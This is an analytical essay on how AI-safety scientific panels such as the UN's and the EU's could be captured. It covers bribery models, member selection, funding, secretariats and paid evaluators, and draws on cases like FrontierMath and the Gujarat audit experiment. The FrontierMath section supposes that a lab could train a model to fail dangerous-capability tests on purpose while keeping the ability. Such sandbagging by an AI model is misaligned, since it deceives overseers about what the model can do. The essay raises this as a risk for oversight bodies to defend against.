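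Nobody knows how often anyone makes such promises. Dal Bó suggests that they could help explain why American interest groups appear to get such large benefits from so little political spending. In data he cites, the benefits were around 10,000 times the spending. There are other possible explanations, including that the spending did not produce the benefits. A lab would find it hard to explain a conditional bribe to 22 scientists without one of them reporting it.

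Capture can be cheap even without complicated promises. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models an outsider who can pay only for individual votes, and members who do not know how strongly the others oppose the proposal. In one example, two of three votes are enough to pass the proposal. Each member would lose an amount between 0 and 1 if it passed, with every value equally likely, and only that member knows the amount. To be certain of winning by bribing two members, the outsider must pay each of them 1, for a total of 2. Bribing all three costs only slightly more than 8/9 in total, because each member then thinks their own vote is less likely to matter and accepts a smaller bribe.

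Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest bribery involves at least about 1.5 times as many members as the vote requires, or the whole committee if it has fewer members than that. The number rises as the members' possible losses become more widely spread, and with enough spread the outsider does best to bribe everyone, however large the committee. On a panel of 40 that needs 21 votes, the outsider would bribe at least 31. Doubling both the size of the committee and the number of votes needed less than doubles the cost. Louis-Sidois and Musolff mention committees of experts, such as those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration, as a possible application. But the members in their model, like those in the basic version of Dal Bó's, care only about the outcome. Experts who also dislike casting a false vote would be more expensive to bribe.

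### Secret votes and unanimity

If members vote in secret, a lab can't tell whose vote was decisive and can reward them only for the panel's overall conclusion. In Dal Bó's basic model, it would then have to compensate a full majority, which is two of the three neighbours or 21 members of a panel of 40. A member with a conscience might also vote honestly, hope that the others did not, and collect the reward anyway.

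Secret votes, however, prevent anyone from holding a member responsible for a bad vote, which shrinks the part of R that comes from fear of exposure. Dal Bó therefore recommends secret votes unless the pressure from individual accountability is both strong and well informed. Public votes also make it possible to replace only the members who voted badly, which should improve a committee over time.

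Dal Bó's example of central banks is useful for an international panel. When he wrote, the European Central Bank voted in secret and the Bank of England in public. Dal Bó thinks this pattern makes sense, because board members who come from particular countries may face pressure from home to put national interests first. An AI expert whose career depends on a government is in a similar position. A public vote would let other scientists criticise a poor judgement, but it would also let the government check whether the expert had obeyed. Publishing the panel's evidence and reasoning without the individual votes would keep some scientific scrutiny. But if the government had an informant in the room, it would learn the votes anyway. Under Dal Bó's model, it is then better to make them public so that everyone has the same information.

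Unanimity defeats Dal Bó's scheme because it makes every vote decisive, but it protects only against outsiders who want a proposal passed. If a panel could declare a model safe only by unanimous vote, a lab would have to win over every doubter, while a rival could prevent the declaration by capturing one member. If the panel needed unanimity to find that a model had crossed a capability threshold, the lab could block the finding for 20 million dollars. Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly on whether to require unanimity, after they have heard the outsider's offers. This rules out costless capture, but if any one member can impose unanimity, that member can then veto the proposal.

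### Drawing members by lot

Random selection makes it harder for an interested party to choose the members, but how well it works depends on how many experts in the pool have a conflict of interest. If a panel of nine is drawn at random from a large pool, the chance that at least five members have a conflict is about 2% when a fifth of the pool does, 27% when two-fifths do, and 50% when half do.

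A larger panel helps as long as fewer than half of the pool have conflicts. With 25 members, the 27% chance of a conflicted majority falls to about 15%. If three-fifths of the pool are conflicted, the larger panel raises that chance from 73% to 85%. Random selection also offers little protection where a single member can block a finding. Even when only a fifth of the pool is conflicted, a panel of nine has an 87% chance of including at least one conflicted member.

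These figures are calculated as if all conflicts of interest biased experts in the same direction. Some experts might have ties to the lab under assessment and others to its competitors, and many people with a conflict would still report honestly. A captured majority should therefore be less likely than a majority with conflicts of interest.

A draw can also hide the members from anyone who wants to bribe them. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022) proposes a way to reverse fraudulent transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, with judges deciding disputed cases. Each judge would know that they had been chosen but not who the others were, and could not prove their selection to anyone. The names would become public only after everyone had voted. By the proposal's own account, these measures would make bribery harder but not impossible.

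The invented figures show how much difference secrecy could make. If the lab knows the nine members in advance and all of them would otherwise vote honestly, it can buy a majority of five for 100 million dollars. If it has to pay before a secret draw from a pool of 200, it needs to capture 100 people for an even chance of a majority, which would cost 2 billion, twice what the finding is worth. But the lab could let it be known that it will reward anyone who serves and votes its way. It would then pay at most nine people, for a total of 180 million.

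A job offer is a good way to capture a panel member. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may do better by promising regulators lucrative future jobs than by paying bribes, because everyone can see that it has rewarded lenient regulators before. A lab could make such a promise to the whole profession without approaching anyone on the panel, so keeping the members' names secret would not protect them from its influence.

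### What each safeguard changes

If a lab needs to capture n members, the total price is n × R/k, and capture is no longer profitable once this reaches S. For the 24 to 16 vote, the table gives the value each quantity would need for the total price to equal S if the others stayed the same.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Value needed | Safeguards that act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a member of each dollar spent (k) | 0.1 | 0.008 | Limits on gifts and outside pay, cooling-off periods |
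| Worth of honesty to a member (R) | $2 million | $25 million | Disclosure, investigation, penalties, professional reputation |
| Members the lab must capture (n) | 4 | 50 | Voting rules, panel size, random selection |
| Gain from a hidden finding (S) | $1 billion | $80 million | Repeated assessments, smaller consequences for each finding |

None of these changes looks easy alone, and the required number of members is larger than the panel. But the effects of lowering k and raising R multiply. If stricter rules cut k to 0.02 and better detection raised R to $5 million, each member would cost $250 million to capture, and four would cost as much as the lab could gain.

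Laffont and Tirole emphasise the last row. In their model, Congress responds to the danger of collusion by reducing the firm's stake in what the agency reports, even though this makes regulation less efficient. A panel could do something similar by reassessing each AI model every few months with different members. A lab that paid to hide a finding would gain only the time until the next assessment, when it would have to pay again. Shorter halts would also reduce S, but a halt too short to matter to the lab might be too short to improve safety.

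### Influence without a trade

The model assumes that an interested party can only offer rewards. A government can also threaten a member's job, funding or family, and it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. The price of a vote matters little to a party that can influence appointments and fill the panel with people who already agree with it. Members also persuade one another, so the support of one widely respected expert might be worth several votes. A panel that works by consensus may not vote at all.

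Some influence involves neither rewards nor threats. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models capture as industry changing what an official wants. This is close to cultural capture, and a member who comes to share a lab's outlook will not feel that R is at stake. Some of the industry's efforts in Tai's model also produce useful information, so cutting off all contact between labs and assessors could leave a panel more independent but worse informed.

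*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator whose preferences never change. The government pays the regulator to measure a firm's costs, which takes effort. The firm offers the regulator its own, less accurate measurement free, and the government cannot tell the two apart. With no favours or agreement between them, the regulator saves itself work by passing on the firm's measurement, and the firm benefits from the error.

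One of their examples is Sweden's electricity regulator. When the government asked it for rules on service quality in 2001, it endorsed a voluntary scheme that the industry association had written. Parliament later insisted on independent rules, but the regulator's proposal drew on the structure and compensation amounts in the industry's scheme.

A panel that relied on a lab's own tests because it had no time to run others would be in much the same position as the regulator in Agrell and Gautier's model. Penalties for accepting favours would not help, because the members would have accepted none. In the model, the government can get a better measurement than the firm's only by paying the regulator more and giving it a stake in the quality of the result, and it may decide that the improvement is not worth the extra money.

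## Who appoints the members

Changing four members of a panel can be enough to block a finding. Suppose that 200 qualified experts apply for a panel of 40, and that 120 of them would conclude from the evidence that a model had crossed a halt threshold. A panel drawn by lot would, on average, have 24 members who held that view and 16 who did not. A selector who wanted to block the finding could instead choose 20 experts from each side. The panel would look balanced, but a finding that needed 21 votes would fail. Outsiders could detect the manipulation only if they knew what the rejected applicants thought.

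### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel asked the Secretary-General to publish an open call with criteria and to recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to complete a form in English and send a CV of at most three pages. The post was unpaid. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

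The ITU, UNESCO and the UN secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) reviewed the applications. UN Geneva's *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) reports that Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, said the nominees were chosen for their expertise in AI, with geography and gender balance also considered. Secretary-General António Guterres sent the list of 19 women and 21 men to the General Assembly in early February 2026.

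Governments could influence the result in two ways. They could nominate candidates, and the resolution required the Secretary-General to give these nominations "due consideration", though not to accept them. In its explanation of the process, the UN repeats this phrase but does not say how much a nomination counted or which of the 40 members had one. Governments also had the final vote, but they voted on the list as a whole, so a state that disliked one expert could not remove that person without opposing the other 39.

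### The vote and the objections

The General Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February, the Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She was objecting to the panel's existence, which the Assembly had approved by consensus less than six months earlier. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported two further objections, both about the panel's membership. Lovelace criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel and said that the United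 States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

The complaint about transparency has some basis. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but these don't explain why one qualified applicant was chosen over another. The fear of authoritarian influence is harder to support from the membership alone. Of the 40 members, two come from China, one from Russia and two from the United States. A few members could slow or soften a report that depends on broad agreement, but they could not write it alone, and their nationality is no evidence that they would try. The United States also had its own interest in a weak panel, since most of the leading labs are American. Lovelace told the Assembly that the technologies in question would determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

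Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said that, "based on available information", Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's summary of the meeting records no reply from Russia or Neznamov, whom the Associated Press describes as an expert in AI regulation, ethics and governance. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so it did not have to decide whether the objection was sound.

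Mexico's representative defended the selection, citing its "solid balance" of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development and the reflection and diligence behind it. The representative also regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the list as a whole. The published list supports the claim of balance better than the claim of diligence, because the selection was not done in public.

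Governments had argued about their own role long before the vote. Oweke recalls the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Developing countries wanted more involvement in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Developed countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke used to negotiate for the bloc of 134 developing countries, so someone from the other side might describe the dispute differently.

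Both positions suited the countries that held them. An open competition judged on expertise favours countries with many well-known AI researchers, while a government with few of them has more to gain from the right to nominate candidates. There was wide agreement that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

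### Selection by a regulator, and by a chair

The European Commission chose the 60 members of the EU's panel itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), it issues a call for applications, selects experts against published criteria and fills vacancies from a reserve list of qualified applicants. It consults a board of member states' representatives on the number of experts, but no assembly votes on the names. Candidates may include a statement from a national authority vouching for their expertise, which gives governments a small way to influence the selection. Tech Policy Press reported that hundreds of people applied and that member states had drastically restricted the Commission's freedom of choice. For instance, the regulation includes rules on how many experts may come from each country.

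This method makes it hard for a single state to place a sympathiser, but it requires much trust in the Commission. The panel can embarrass the Commission's AI Office by raising an alert about a danger the office has missed. The Commission might prefer experts who are slow to raise alerts if it wanted to attract labs to Europe, or quick to raise them if it wanted to justify its powers. There is no evidence that it chose members for either reason.

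The British government picked Yoshua Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report* after the first AI safety summit in 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes his group of 96 experts. It included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some of these advisers were close to the bodies that nominated them. The list published by the UK government includes ministry officials from Kenya and New Zealand and, for Japan, the chief technology officer of Sony.

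The advisers could comment on drafts, but the independent writers had full discretion over the text. A government could therefore make its case through an adviser it trusted but could not remove a finding. The drawback is that much depends on the chair and on whoever appoints the chair.

### The oil company and the climate panel's chair

In 2001, the oil company ExxonMobil tried to have the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) replaced. The IPCC assesses climate research for the world's governments. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had worked in the Clinton White House, had chaired it since 1997. On 6 February, 17 days after George W. Bush became president, an ExxonMobil official sent the new administration a memo about American representation at the IPCC. The memo included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

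The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo under the freedom of information law and released it in April 2002. That month, the United States backed a rival candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist who ran an energy research institute in New Delhi. On 19 April, governments elected Pachauri with 76 votes to Watson's 49.

The memo shows that ExxonMobil raised Watson's removal with the White House. The United States later supported another candidate and Watson lost, but any link between the memo and these events is inferred. The administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time, in March 2001, and it may have wanted a new chair even if ExxonMobil had not asked for one. More than a year passed between the memo and the vote.

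It is also not clear that American support decided the election. The result would have changed only if at least 14 of the countries that voted for Pachauri had voted for Watson instead. The United States could have influenced other governments, but many developing countries had their own reason to choose Pachauri, because both previous chairs had come from rich countries.

The case also fails to meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that policy move away from the public interest. The IPCC's findings became stronger under Pachauri, even if ExxonMobil had hoped for weaker ones. In 2001, under Watson, the panel had judged it "likely" that human activity caused most of the recent warming. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely".

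One reason may be that an IPCC chair has limited control over what the reports conclude. Hundreds of authors write them over several years, and outside experts and governments review the drafts. The chair of a small AI panel with a few months to judge a model would probably have more influence, so a similar attempt could do more damage there.

### Whether appointees favour those who chose them

The IPCC case is a single election. Sport provides far more data, because several judges mark the same performance and a researcher can compare their marks. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), the economist Eric Zitzewitz compared marks in ski jumping and figure skating and found that judges in both sports gave athletes from their own country higher marks than the other judges did.

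When a ski-jumping judge favoured a compatriot, the other judges tended to compensate by marking that athlete slightly lower. But in figure skating, the other judges tended to add to the advantage, in patterns that suggested blocs and vote trading.

The international ski federation selected the Olympic ski-jumping judges centrally, and judges who had shown more national bias were less likely to be chosen. National federations selected the Olympic skating judges, and there the more biased judges were more likely to be chosen. National federations apparently valued judges who helped their own skaters, while the international ski federation had no reason to favor any country's jumpers.

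This is the closest evidence available on whether the appointing body matters, but it compares only two sports. Ski jumping leaves less to the judges, because part of the score depends on the length of the jump and the highest and lowest of the five style marks are dropped. Skating judges therefore had more room for bias, whoever chose them. This objection applies less to the finding about which judges reached the Olympics, because that finding comes from comparing judges within the same sport.

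After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union tried to solve the problem by no longer revealing which judge had given which mark. National federations still chose the judges, but neither a federation nor a partner in a deal could verify that a judge had done as promised. Secret votes have the same effect in Dal Bó's model.

Zitzewitz tested the change in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014). Anonymity made it impossible to compare individual judges, so he compared skaters' scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. This measure captures both a judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge obtained from others. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose slightly after the reform.

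The skating union changed its scoring system at about the same time, so anonymity may not have caused the rise. Still, the result does not support the hope that secrecy would remove the bias. A plausible explanation is that a federation does not need to see a judge's marks if it has chosen someone whose sympathies it already knows. Secrecy also prevented journalists and the public from identifying biased judges. The union ended anonymous judging in 2016.

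The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, gets its members in a way more like the UN panel's. National groups of lawyers nominate candidates, and the General Assembly and the Security Council elect 15 judges. A state that has a case before the court but no judge of its nationality can appoint one for that case. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, 2005) analysed the judges' votes since the court began work in 1946.

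Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time when it was a party. Judges with no leaning would support a given party about half the time on average, since every vote favours one side or the other. Judges whose own states were not involved tended to favour countries about as rich as their own. There was weaker evidence that they also favoured countries with similar political systems, and little or no evidence that military alliances or regional blocs affected their votes.

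Election by an international body therefore did not produce judges who were neutral about their own states. But the 90% figure does not show that governments instructed them. Judges trained in a country's legal tradition may sincerely find its arguments convincing, and a state that appoints a judge for one case will look for someone who already accepts its position. Some states may also have had stronger cases than others, though this cannot easily explain so large a gap.

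These studies are most informative about AI panel members who have to judge a lab from their own country. They are less informative about most of the UN panel's current work, which is summarising research on a whole field. Its members share responsibility for a text with references that other scientists can check, whereas a skating judge only gives a score. The studies also find it hard to separate loyalty to an appointer from ordinary national sympathy, because loyalty to the federation and loyalty to the country would lead a skating judge to favour the same skaters. An expert nominated by a government might therefore behave like an expert of the same nationality who applied without a nomination.

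### Chairs, rapporteurs and secretariats

Every panel needs people to run its meetings, divide up the work and write the first draft. Their appointments attract much less attention than the list of members, and a party that failed to influence the membership could try to influence who fills these roles instead.

The UN panel elects its own leaders. Its two co-chairs must come from countries at different levels of development, one developed and the other developing, and it can also choose as many as three vice-chairs. It elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at its first meeting on 3 March 2026. Members who have just met will tend to elect people they have heard of, but no government or UN official makes the choice. The EU panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them.

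The Commission has more freedom in assigning work. For each task that the AI Office requests, the Commission may appoint one panel member as rapporteur, who leads the work, and two others as contributors. It must consult the chair but does not need the chair's consent. Even if 45 of the 60 experts thought a model was dangerous, the Commission could assign the work to three of the 15 who did not. Requests for information from a lab should also come from a rapporteur rather than an ordinary member, with the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether to pursue them.

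Members can resist by preparing an alert on their own initiative, which the Commission cannot prevent by giving the job to someone else. However, the AI Office, the regulator that receives the panel's advice, also helps to decide who writes it and under what rules, because it provides the panel's secretariat together with the Commission's research centre. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest, proposes the rules of procedure and must agree to them before the panel can adopt them.

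The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists nine rapporteurs, none of whom is a member of the panel. They come from UN agencies and departments, including three from UNESCO and two from the ITU. Gill coordinates the secretariat, and his office, ODET, supplies much of its staff. UNESCO, the ITU and ODET, which reviewed the applicants, therefore also help to run the panel. This may only reflect where the UN's AI specialists work, but it gives the same officials a chance to influence both the choice of members and the panel's work.

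Oweke reports that many governments were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to ODET and preferred to draw on a working group of all the UN bodies that deal with AI. They intended it to provide practical support, not to advise the panel or drive its decisions. The resolution mentions that group but leaves the arrangements to the Secretary-General, who put ODET's head in charge. The UN maintains that the secretariat has an "enabling" role and does not direct the scientific work, although it can give substantive support if the panel asks.

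UN agencies have interests of their own. According to Oweke, shrinking donations lead them to compete for mandates and lobby governments for larger ones. An agency might gain from a report that identified a problem in its own field and recommended more international work on it, even if no state or lab was involved. Whether an agency counts as an interested party is partly a matter of definition, but a draft that favoured the agency would be just as misleading.

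The panel was also short of time. It produced its preliminary report within three months of its first meeting, after a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. Its members were unpaid and had other jobs. Whoever drafts a passage under such conditions has an advantage, because tired colleagues are more likely to correct a sentence than to replace it. A subtle change of emphasis would be almost impossible to trace in the published text.

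Three staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. The UN sensibly made them answerable to the panel for content and to the university only for administrative matters, so the university is not supposed to influence the text. The report does not describe a similar arrangement for the nine rapporteurs, or exactly what they did.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for a clear firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, ODET, because ODET has its own policy mandate. Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel did not explain how it chose its topics. The panel's report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members research, and much less space to the harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues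 do not doubt those members' integrity, but they object that readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the importance of the subject or the make-up of the panel.

There is a reasonable case for the panel's emphasis, given how quickly frontier models are improving, but the panel could have made it openly. At the vote in February, the British representative asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for much the same thing. Such rules would make it easier to notice if an official or a chair had steered the work.

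### Legitimacy and insulation

The main argument for involving governments, despite the risks of state nomination, is that they have to act on what a panel finds. Oweke thinks governments accept scientific bodies that respond to their priorities and represent their circumstances, and that a panel with no connection to them may produce findings they ignore. At the IPCC, governments also approve the summary of each report line by line. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that this makes them active participants and gives them a sense of ownership of the text.

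A sense of ownership among states would matter even more for a panel whose findings could halt training. A state told to stop its leading lab would look for a reason to reject the finding, and an obvious one would be that it trusted nobody on the panel. The UN panel had wide support in the General Assembly, but the United States, the state that matters most for frontier AI, voted against it despite the panel's two American members. A formal right of nomination probably would not have changed that vote either, because the United States objected to the UN dealing with the subject at all.

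Government involvement also brings delay and open political pressure. Oweke observes that approval at the IPCC has grown harder as climate change has become more politicised, and that its assessment cycles last six to seven years. A capability assessment that took a tenth as long might still arrive after the lab had moved on to another model. Governments also still disagree about how the IPCC should choose its experts. In submissions to a review of its principles, published by the IPCC, Kenya asked for clearer criteria and better representation of Africa, while Japan warned that more criteria could make selection too complicated.

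A panel insulated from governments can still be influenced by whoever chooses its members. Scientists could choose them. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, lead the search for scientific consensus on AI policy, but does not propose that it appoint an official panel. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and that many of its participants work in the industry. A panel chosen by such a community might be well protected from governments but still vulnerable to influence from AI labs.

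A central selector like the Secretary-General has no single lab or country to favour, which may be why the comparable arrangement worked better in ski jumping. But having one selector also means an interested party has only one office to influence. António Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so if the panel survives, a successor will draw up the list for the terms that begin in 2029. The United States and China, which have the leading labs, can each veto candidates for Secretary-General as permanent members of the Security Council, so they have a say over who chooses the people who assess those labs.

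A compromise is to let governments propose experts and have someone else choose among them. The IPCC selects its authors this way, as Bommasani describes. Governments and organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau of experts picks from the nominations. Every state can put forward people it trusts, but none has a right to a particular seat. This works less well if a government nominates only loyalists, or if governments control the body that chooses. At the IPCC, governments elect the bureau's members.

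The UN's method is already close to this, and its open call also admits people no government would nominate. However, the UN does not publish who nominated each successful candidate or why the reviewers preferred that person. Doing so would have some drawbacks, since a member known to be a government's nominee might come under more pressure to please it, and reviewers might write blander assessments. But the Assembly could have examined this information when Ukraine objected to a candidate.

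## Who pays for the panel and lends it staff

Members of the UN panel work without pay, but their travel, meetings and secretariat cost money. A donor who can withdraw that money has influence over all 40 members at once, without winning over any of them individually. An interested party can also pay the evaluators whose results the panel reads, or lend the panel staff who stay on the lender's payroll. Each dependency needs its own remedy, because a panel with a secure budget could still rely on tests that a lab had paid for.

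### The UN panel's donors

The UN General Assembly created the panel without giving it a new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. These contributions had to be public, but the resolution does not bar AI labs from donating.

Existing resources were scarce. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked how a UN without money would support the panel. Guterres answered that there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest and that he expected member states to pay their dues. Asked next whether the United States would pay, he said that obligations were obligations.

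The panel's preliminary report, published by the United Nations in July 2026, names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam. The secretariat thanks them for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says the panel could not have done its work without them.

Tucker and colleagues object that this list leaves out the amounts, any conditions, and how much of the support was money. They say the omissions are "not evidence of capture", but they find it awkward that a panel which warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. Their article discloses that one of its writers, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and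 that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. It doesn't give the amounts of those grants.

The donors' identities are fairly reassuring. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, so a finding against a frontier lab would harm Germany, Japan or Spain much less than it would harm either of those countries. There is also no obvious sign that the donors got what they might have wanted. Tucker and colleagues, for example, complain that the report undervalues existing rules such as the EU's AI Act, which Germany and Spain must both apply.

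The missing amounts still matter because a panel with four equal donors could lose one and carry on with a smaller programme, while a donor that gave 80% of the budget could close the panel by withdrawing. Conditions on funding also matter, because a donor that pays only for a brief on one subject influences what the panel studies, even if it never sees a draft.

Tucker and colleagues recommend ring-fenced or pooled contributions. Ring-fencing stops the UN from spending the panel's money on anything else. In a pool, donors pay into a common fund and cannot attach their share to a particular report, so they cannot choose its subject. A donor that supplies most of the pool can still threaten to leave it, but payment in advance for the panel's full three-year term would weaken that threat.

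Moving the panel onto the UN's regular budget would replace donations with compulsory dues, but the panel would still depend on governments. The United States, the largest contributor to that budget, voted against appointing the panel. Whoever manages the money also needs some distance from the science, because an office that has to ask the same donors for money next year has a reason to avoid displeasing them. Two members of the panel's secretariat handle fundraising and logistics, and both work for ODET.

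### When a lab pays its own evaluator

The UN panel relies on tests run by others. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's report criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence that developers produced. Results from outside evaluators would be better, provided their income does not depend on pleasing developers.

Outsiders usually evaluate frontier models only when a lab invites or pays them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A lab that can choose its evaluator will tend to return to one whose results it likes. Evaluators know this, and some may soften their findings to keep the client. But the arrangement favours leniency even if every evaluator is honest, because those who sincerely see little danger will get more work than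 those who see a lot.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual example of assessments paid for by the party being assessed. Banks paid agencies to rate the safety of their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

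Research on rating agencies supports this explanation. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of a single agency, where the internal team that monitored ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

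### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A lab can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems it had created to measure what frontier models can do. The next month, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best score of 2.0%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

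The full arrangement became public only later. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published this explanation, so it could not yet use the set to confirm the o3 score. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

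It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI announced o3. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. They did not know about OpenAI's role, according to an online post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism. It said its contract had always allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it should have done so more systematically. It promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and data access from the start. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

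The o3 score may still be genuine. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed it was, but said the group could not vouch for it before completing its own tests. Even without training on the problems, a lab that holds them can gain an advantage over competitors that don't, for example by checking which of several experimental versions of a model solves the most.

OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath. If a high score on a test of dangerous abilities could trigger a halt, a lab would want a low one, and early access to the questions would be just as useful. The lab could train its model to refuse those questions or answer them incorrectly while leaving the underlying ability intact. A panel that relied on such a test would need to know who had paid for it, who had seen the questions and when.

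### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required the more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's air and water, and report to both the factory and the regulator.

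The scheme had respectable safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

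Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system. The other half kept the old one. In the reformed system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
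- engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these "back-checks" earned more.

The bonus did not raise average pay. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

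Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also measured pollution at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

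The reform reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some misreporting continued, as auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories they were assigned than at those that hired them, so the reform probably did not work mainly by attracting more honest firms.

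Factories under the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which ordered closures or cut off utilities mostly when pollution was many times over the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to improve, even after their auditors began telling the truth.

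### Why the parts belong together

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the reformed system got all of them. There were too few factories to test the changes separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would have had little effect alone. Auditors who received higher pay without back-checks could have kept the extra money and reported as before. With back-checks alone, factories would still have preferred lenient auditors. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to take the measurements.

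Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and only at factories in the reformed system. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

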